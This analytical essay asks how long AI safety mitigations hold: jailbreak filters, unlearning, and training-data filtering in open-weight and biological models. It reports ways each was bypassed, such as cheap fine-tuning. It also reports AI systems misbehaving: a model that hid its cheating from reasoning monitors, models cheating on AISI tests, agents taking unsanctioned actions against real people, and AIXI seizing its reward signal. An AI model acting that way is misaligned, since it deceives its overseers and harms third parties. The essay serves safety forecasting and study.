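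Companies face a different pressure. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes the two security economists as saying that most users can't tell good security from bad, so developers don't get paid for improving it. One example is RapidRemote, a remote-control program for PCs described in Schneier's 1998 newsletter. Its maker advertised "layers of sophisticated security features," but by default it didn't encrypt anything, and if the user switched encryption on, an eavesdropper could break it by trying at most 256 values. Schneier thought the advertising made RapidRemote more dangerous than a program with no security.

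Pressure to get a paper accepted or to sell a product doesn't explain the earliest claims very well. rain.forest.puppy was giving advice in a hacker magazine, and Graham's essay described a spam filter that anyone could copy.

### Success without a definition

Gates never defined what "solved" meant for spam, so Microsoft could still argue in 2006 that he had been right.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that the move from image classifiers to language models has made a successful attack harder to define. Image researchers can limit how much an attack changes each image and count the wrong labels. Jailbreak researchers usually set no such limit on the prompt, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence and it does, some tests would count that as a jailbreak,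 even though the user has learned nothing.

Rando and colleagues also think the problem has become harder to solve. Text can't be adjusted as finely as pixels, so programs were worse than people at finding the strongest jailbreaks. Defenders therefore couldn't automatically generate the worst attacks to test or train against.

Evaluation is harder too, because researchers often use a language model to judge whether answers are harmful. Suppose a designer uses that same model as a filter and blocks every answer it classifies as harmful. The defense will get a perfect score even if the model misses half of the harmful answers, because the filter and the judge miss the same ones.

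*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows how much scoring details can matter. The researchers kept the attack, prompts, defense and judge the same, and changed only which text the defense received during scoring. Depending on that choice, the defense had a statistically significant benefit in three of four comparisons or in none, and a stronger attack wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Many tests also leave out how often a defense wrongly flags legitimate users' inputs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published evaluations of agent security omit this false positive rate. Even a low rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Arp and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate inputs. If there is one attack for every 100 legitimate inputs, the detector raises 100 false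 alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

Defenses for image classifiers are the hardest to explain this way, because researchers had an exact definition of success and most of the defenses still failed. Rando and colleagues concede that even small changes to images remain a largely unsolved problem after a decade of work. NIST's competition had an even stricter definition, and researchers broke about half of the submissions. An exact definition mainly makes failures easier to prove, which may be one reason both fields have such long lists of broken defenses.

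Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than adversarial images. A jailbreak defense only has to prevent certain behavior, whatever the context, while an image classifier has to label every picture correctly.

### When a quick fix makes sense

A defense can be worth deploying even if attackers will soon beat it. Suppose scalping costs the concert-ticket site $100 a day, and the engineer spent $300 worth of her time on the six-ticket rule. Nobody got around the rule for nine days, and it had paid for itself after three. If she had spent those nine days designing something better, the site would have lost $900.

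A stronger defense can also be the worse choice when there are few attackers. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are very unlikely and mistakes do little harm, any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be unacceptable. Mądry's adversarial training makes a network mislabel more unaltered images, so it would be a poor fit for an app that sorts holiday photographs, since hardly anyone would attack it.

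Some simple fixes hold up well. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 500-round campaigns in which an automated attacker adapted to each defense. The strongest defenses that relied on the model to protect itself held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed, while a simple filter on the model's output let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks. However, the attacker couldn't see inside the system, and preventing leaks is a narrower task than blocking every harmful answer.

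Many designers of first fixes also made modest claims. Jain and colleagues called their jailbreak filters "baseline defenses," and the course on writing prompts presented delimiters only as a helpful technique. A later bypass doesn't show that either was wrong to suggest a defense that takes little effort.

A quick fix does more harm when it persuades people that they don't need a better one, as magic quotes probably did for many PHP programmers.

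## Forecasting whether an AI safety mitigation will hold

Suppose an AI company announces a new mitigation, meaning a measure that should reduce some risk from its models, and a forecaster has to estimate the chance that it will still work in two years. The natural starting point is a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. With the first fixes as the reference class, the argument runs:

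1. The new mitigation resembles the first fixes of the past.
2. Attackers got past most of those once somebody tried seriously.
3. Somebody will try seriously to get past the new one.
4. So somebody will probably succeed.

Any of the first three statements can be wrong. People may overestimate how many past defenses failed, the new mitigation may face a different kind of pressure, or attackers may not bother with it.

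### Twelve breaks in twelve trials

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses for language models and beat them all. Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula, turns a run like this into a forecast. It starts by treating every failure rate f between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s failures in n trials, the chance that the next trial fails is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For twelve failures in twelve trials, that is 13/14, or about 93%. The formula comes from weighting each possible rate by how well it explains the results. If the true rate is f, the chance of twelve failures in a row is f¹², so the weighted average of f is

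∫ f · f¹² df / ∫ f¹² df = (1/14) / (1/13) = 13/14, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

The rule assumes that the 12 defenses are a random sample of the kind the forecaster cares about. Suppose researchers had published 40 defenses and an attacker broke the 12 that looked easiest to break. The failure rate among the 40 could then be anything from 30% to 100%. If attackers publish only their successes, 12 breaks in 12 trials are no evidence about the rate, and the best estimate is still the 50% that Laplace's rule starts from.

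Nasr and colleagues chose well-known defenses rather than the easiest targets, so their sample is probably much better than that. But the twelve trials weren't independent, because one team attacked all twelve defenses with a few related methods. The defenses fall into four groups (prompts, training, detectors and secret checks). If we count each group as one trial, Laplace's rule gives 5/6, or 83%.

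NIST's post-quantum competition, which fixed its list of designs before anyone knew which would fail, gives 34/71, or 48%. The choice of reference class therefore matters far more than the formula.

### No breaks in 3,000 hours

Companies more often report a long series of attacks that all failed. An early version of Anthropic's guard classifiers, for example, survived about 3,000 hours of attempts at a universal jailbreak.

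Suppose attackers find breaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3000λ). To get a 95% upper bound on λ, we look for the rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

e^(−3000λ) = 0.05, so 3000λ ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 1 per 1,000 hours

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound after N hours without a successful attack is about 3/N. If 1,000 people then attack the product for ten hours each, there could be up to ten successful attacks on average under this bound. The true rate could be much lower, or zero. But to lower the bound to one successful attack in 10,000 hours, testers would need 30,000 hours without one.

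This calculation wrongly treats all hours as equal. If a specialist would find a break in 40 hours and a hobbyist never would, we learn nothing about the specialist from 3,000 hours of work by hobbyists. The rate also changes when somebody invents a new method, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did in February 2026 with its automated jailbreaking technique. A program can also make thousands of attempts in an hour, while a person might make twenty.

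A red-teaming report is more useful if it describes who the attackers were, what they knew about the defense, how many queries they made and how much they spent. Even then, its findings apply only to attackers like the ones in the test.

### What the mitigation has to withstand

In all five historical cases, attackers, or researchers acting as attackers, tried to beat the defense. Some AI safety mitigations face a different kind of pressure.

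| Source of pressure | Example | What happens to a gap in the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Human attackers | A jailbreak filter, or protections built into a model that anyone can download | People look for it, use it and share it |
| The training process | A penalty for answers that graders recognize as false | Training may reinforce behavior that exploits it |
| Nobody | A rule that an AI agent must ask before deleting files | Ordinary use hits it now and then |

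The record applies most directly to human attackers. The next jailbreak filter will face many of the same people as the last one, and they will have better tools.

It applies less well to pressure from training, though there is one close parallel. Some image classifiers trained with one-step adversarial training learned to misdirect the gradient instead of becoming robust. This happened without an attacker, because misdirecting the gradient lowered the measured error and training reinforced whatever did that.

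Something similar can happen with language models. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that cheated on programming tasks and wrote about cheating in its reasoning. When they penalized it for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning its intentions. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked.

A rule meant to prevent accidents should keep working about as well as it does now if nothing else changes, because nobody is studying it to find its exceptions. Suppose AI agents at a company attempt 1,000 mistaken deletions a month, and a rule requiring them to ask first stops 99% of them. About ten files a month will be deleted by mistake, both now and next year. Ordinary reliability testing works well here, as long as the tests resemble real use. A forecaster who used the first fixes as a reference class,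 and so assumed that someone would soon defeat the rule, would be too pessimistic.

The same mitigation can face more than one kind of pressure. If the agent also reads email from strangers, someone may send it hidden instructions to delete files without asking, and the 99% figure then no longer predicts much.

### Unlearning

Protections on open-weight models face some of the strongest pressure from human attackers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can remove the filters around the model and fine-tune it, or train it further. The developer can't ban an attacker or take back the copies. Open-weight models also aren't far behind the best closed ones. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

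Unlearning is a proposed protection that trains a finished model further to remove particular knowledge. In March 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues published a method called RMU that disrupts the model's internal numbers when it processes text on a dangerous subject. RMU cut models' scores on multiple-choice questions about biological weapons nearly to the level of guessing.

That September, Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the lost ability by fine-tuning a model on ten unrelated examples. Those examples couldn't have taught the model biology, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. A month later, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts that had supposedly been removed, then tested them on other removed facts that couldn't be inferred from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.

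Unlearning therefore lasted about six months, and it failed much as earlier defenses had. The original test measured whether the model answered the questions, which is weak evidence about whether it still had the knowledge. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues then trained models to withstand fine-tuning, but Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attacker's setup could defeat this training too.

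### Filtering the training data

Removing dangerous material before training starts is a more thorough approach, because the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested this by filtering text related to dangerous biology out of language models' training data. Models trained on the filtered data did as well on general tests as models trained on unfiltered data. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, far more than models that had learned the material and then been made to unlearn it.

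The headline of the University of Oxford's announcement, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025), makes a broader claim than the paper because it leaves out the limits on steps and tokens. The paper's limit of 300 million tokens is not much for an attacker. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full fine-tuning run would take about ten hours on a single high-end chip. At $5 an hour, that would cost $50. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

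The figures in *Deep Ignorance* are still correct because they measure how much fine-tuning the models could withstand. The headline claim is wrong for any attacker with $100, the right text and some technical skill.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, ran a similar test on protein language models. A protein is a chain of molecules called amino acids, and the models learn by filling in amino acids that researchers have hidden. Biologists use the models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release these models openly, and AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some have cited data filtering to justify open release.

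The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering worked as intended before anyone tampered with the models. One test compared each model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On viral proteins, the largest unfiltered model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest, while the largest filtered model scored only 0.071 higher than the smallest. On other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 with or without filtering.

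The protection was uneven, though. Most of the drop in performance was on retroviruses (the family that includes HIV), which the unfiltered models had predicted best. The largest model's score barely changed on the family that includes influenza. A forecaster who knew only the average would overestimate the protection for most of the other virus families.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they filled in hidden amino acids as well as the unfiltered models did. The table shows how much computing this took for the group of viral proteins that needed the most. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations. The researchers give the cost for the largest model, and the other two are calculated at the same price of $4 per hour.

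| Model size | Computing needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million parameters | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion parameters | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

Undoing the filter costs more on larger models, so filtering may protect very large models better. If the cost rose only in proportion to size, undoing the filter on a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. It could cost much more, since going from 150 million to 650 million parameters raised the cost about tenfold. But three sizes are a weak basis for a projection, and Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. They also tried only one kind of attack, and a cheaper one may exist.

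Other researchers have found the same weakness in Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers filtered out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Nine months after its release, Black, Hanke, Maiwald and colleagues (2025) reported that fine-tuning on the missing genomes restored some of the abilities the filter was meant to prevent. Wei, Siegel and Henderson argue in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that such a model can retain some of the filtered knowledge anyway. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a person with no biology expertise who used an AI coding agent to undo Evo 2's filtering in one weekend. The need for technical skill is becoming less of a barrier to misusing these models.

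Filtering is an improvement on unlearning. An attacker has to find the missing data and pay for a substantial training run, whereas fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples was enough to reverse the unlearning method RMU. Filtering should also hold up better on a model that a company keeps on its own servers, where outsiders can't freely fine-tune it. They can still paste the missing information into a prompt, which may restore some of what the filter removed.

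Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not enough and that developers may also have to restrict access to the models or the dangerous data. Their results give some support for restricting data, because models that hadn't trained on a virus family mostly couldn't make up for it by training on others. Restricting access to a model works only if attackers can't build their own copy. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can build such a copy from the limited information developers publish.

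### The dispute over the "security mindset"

Some AI safety researchers think the habits of computer security apply to AI even when no human is attacking it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued this in MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017).

In the dialogue, a security expert describes a flaw so rare that testing a billion random inputs a second wouldn't reveal it before the end of the universe, though someone who understood the program might find it quickly. The expert adds, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Any process that strongly selects for an unusual outcome can find flaws that random testing would miss.

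Yudkowsky also distinguishes the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia," which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. An ordinarily paranoid programmer encrypts the file of users' passwords and hides the key, while a programmer with the security mindset stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can compare with what a user types but can't turn back into the password. The system then no longer relies on nobody finding the key. Yudkowsky similarly recommends that an advanced AI stop and wait for approval if it improves by more than a set amount, so that safety doesn't depend on an operator noticing in time.

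Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, also by Yudkowsky, concedes that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right. But designers must still ask how the AI could get more of what it pursues in ways they didn't intend. The article's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that programmers would control this signal to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the signal itself.

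The same page gives a reference-class argument that the next attempt at AI safety will probably not be a complete solution, because most previous attempts were not. But a complete solution is a very high standard, and an attempt that falls short of it can still reduce the risk.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that security is the wrong model for training an AI to have good values. If a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will adapt until it blocks almost none. But if an alignment technique produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, nothing in training will adapt to defeat it, so the technique is close to a full solution.

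Pope agrees that people attack AI models after release, but argues that the adversaries in those cases are the users. ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations toward prompts that would jailbreak it. Pope also doesn't think good values require perfect robustness. Torture could make nearly anyone act badly, but a decent person tries to avoid being tortured, and an AI could likewise try to avoid inputs that would corrupt it. Pope concedes that a bad enough failure would create a real adversary, the misaligned AI itself, but thinks the goal should be to avoid creating one and that this is much easier than defending against one.

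Pope also doubts that AI researchers can learn from breaking things as cryptographers do, because experts often disagree about whether a reported flaw in an alignment technique matters.

Pope is right that 99% means something different when nobody is looking for the remaining 1%, which is a good reason not to apply the record of broken filters to every kind of alignment research. But Pope underrates the pressure that training itself creates. Nobody was attacking the networks that misdirected their gradients or the model that stopped mentioning its cheating, yet in both cases training led them to exploit a gap in what the developers measured. Pope advises against rewarding an AI for bad actions, but admits that this is hard when developers don't know exactly what their methods reward.

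The two therefore disagree mostly about how often training rewards the wrong thing and how badly the resulting model behaves. Neither settled that with measurements. More recent events partly support each side. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. It has also disclosed that AI agents in one such test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, including the attempt, delayed by a CAPTCHA, to register a PyPI account. These agents were pursuing a task that people had given them, which is quite different from plotting against their developers. But a safeguard that gets in the way of such an agent's task does face an intelligent opponent, at least while the task lasts.

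### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Forecasters have made few checkable numerical predictions about defenses. The best-known come from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks, competing for prizes of $5,000 per benchmark. The table shows the results for 30 June 2022.

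| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 images altered by an attacker | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Of the four benchmarks, only the one for robustness to attack showed slower progress than forecast. The miss was fairly small, and the result was within the range forecasters considered plausible, while the results for MATH and MMLU were outside their 90% ranges. Four benchmarks over one year are too little evidence for a general rule, but the difference persisted. Forecasters had expected 52% on MATH by 2025, but models were scoring above 97% on a 500-question subset by then. On CIFAR-10, the best score was still 71% when *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024)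 raised it by about three points, so researchers took until at least 2023 to reach the level forecast for June 2022.

Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in*, covers only the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. AI experts did better than generalist forecasters with strong records, who again expected too little progress. Attackers can use the same models, so a forecaster who underestimates how fast models improve will probably also underestimate how soon an automated attacker will beat a filter.

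Predictions about jailbreaks have mostly been too vague to score. Anthropic's warning that new techniques might beat its classifiers and David C's doubts about a proper fix for prompt injection are both sensible, but neither includes both a probability and a deadline. Forecasters could score a question such as "By 1 December 2027, will anyone outside the company publicly demonstrate a single method that gets detailed answers to at least five of these eight questions?"

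### Questions to ask about a new mitigation

1. **What would count as failure, and by when?** One forbidden answer is a much lower bar than a universal jailbreak.
2. **Who gains by getting past it?** If nobody does, and training doesn't reward it either, ordinary reliability figures are a better guide than the history of broken defenses.
3. **What can the attacker change?** Someone who has the weights can retrain the model, while someone who hides text in a web page may get only one try.
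4. **Who has already tried to break it?** A failed attack by skilled outsiders who knew the design is worth far more than thousands of hours by people who didn't.
5. **Does it remove the weakness or block known ways of using it?** Parameterized queries removed one. RMU left the dangerous knowledge in the weights.
6. **How easily can other people copy a successful attack, and how quickly can the defender respond?** A company can retrain a filter on its own servers within weeks, but it can't repair a model that people have already downloaded.
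7. **What else stands in the way?** A filter that fails once in a hundred attempts may be good enough if the company bans accounts after the third suspicious request, and useless if it doesn't.

The answers can lead to very different forecasts for the same mitigation. For a new jailbreak filter on a popular chatbot, the chance that somebody will get one forbidden answer past it within a year is probably above 95%, since most earlier filters lasted days or weeks. The chance that somebody will publicly report a universal jailbreak in that time might be 70%. AISI has found one in every system it tested, but finding one now takes experts much longer, and they don't always publish. The chance that the company will have given up on this kind of filter by then is perhaps 5%, because operators have kept nearly all of the first fixes in some form.
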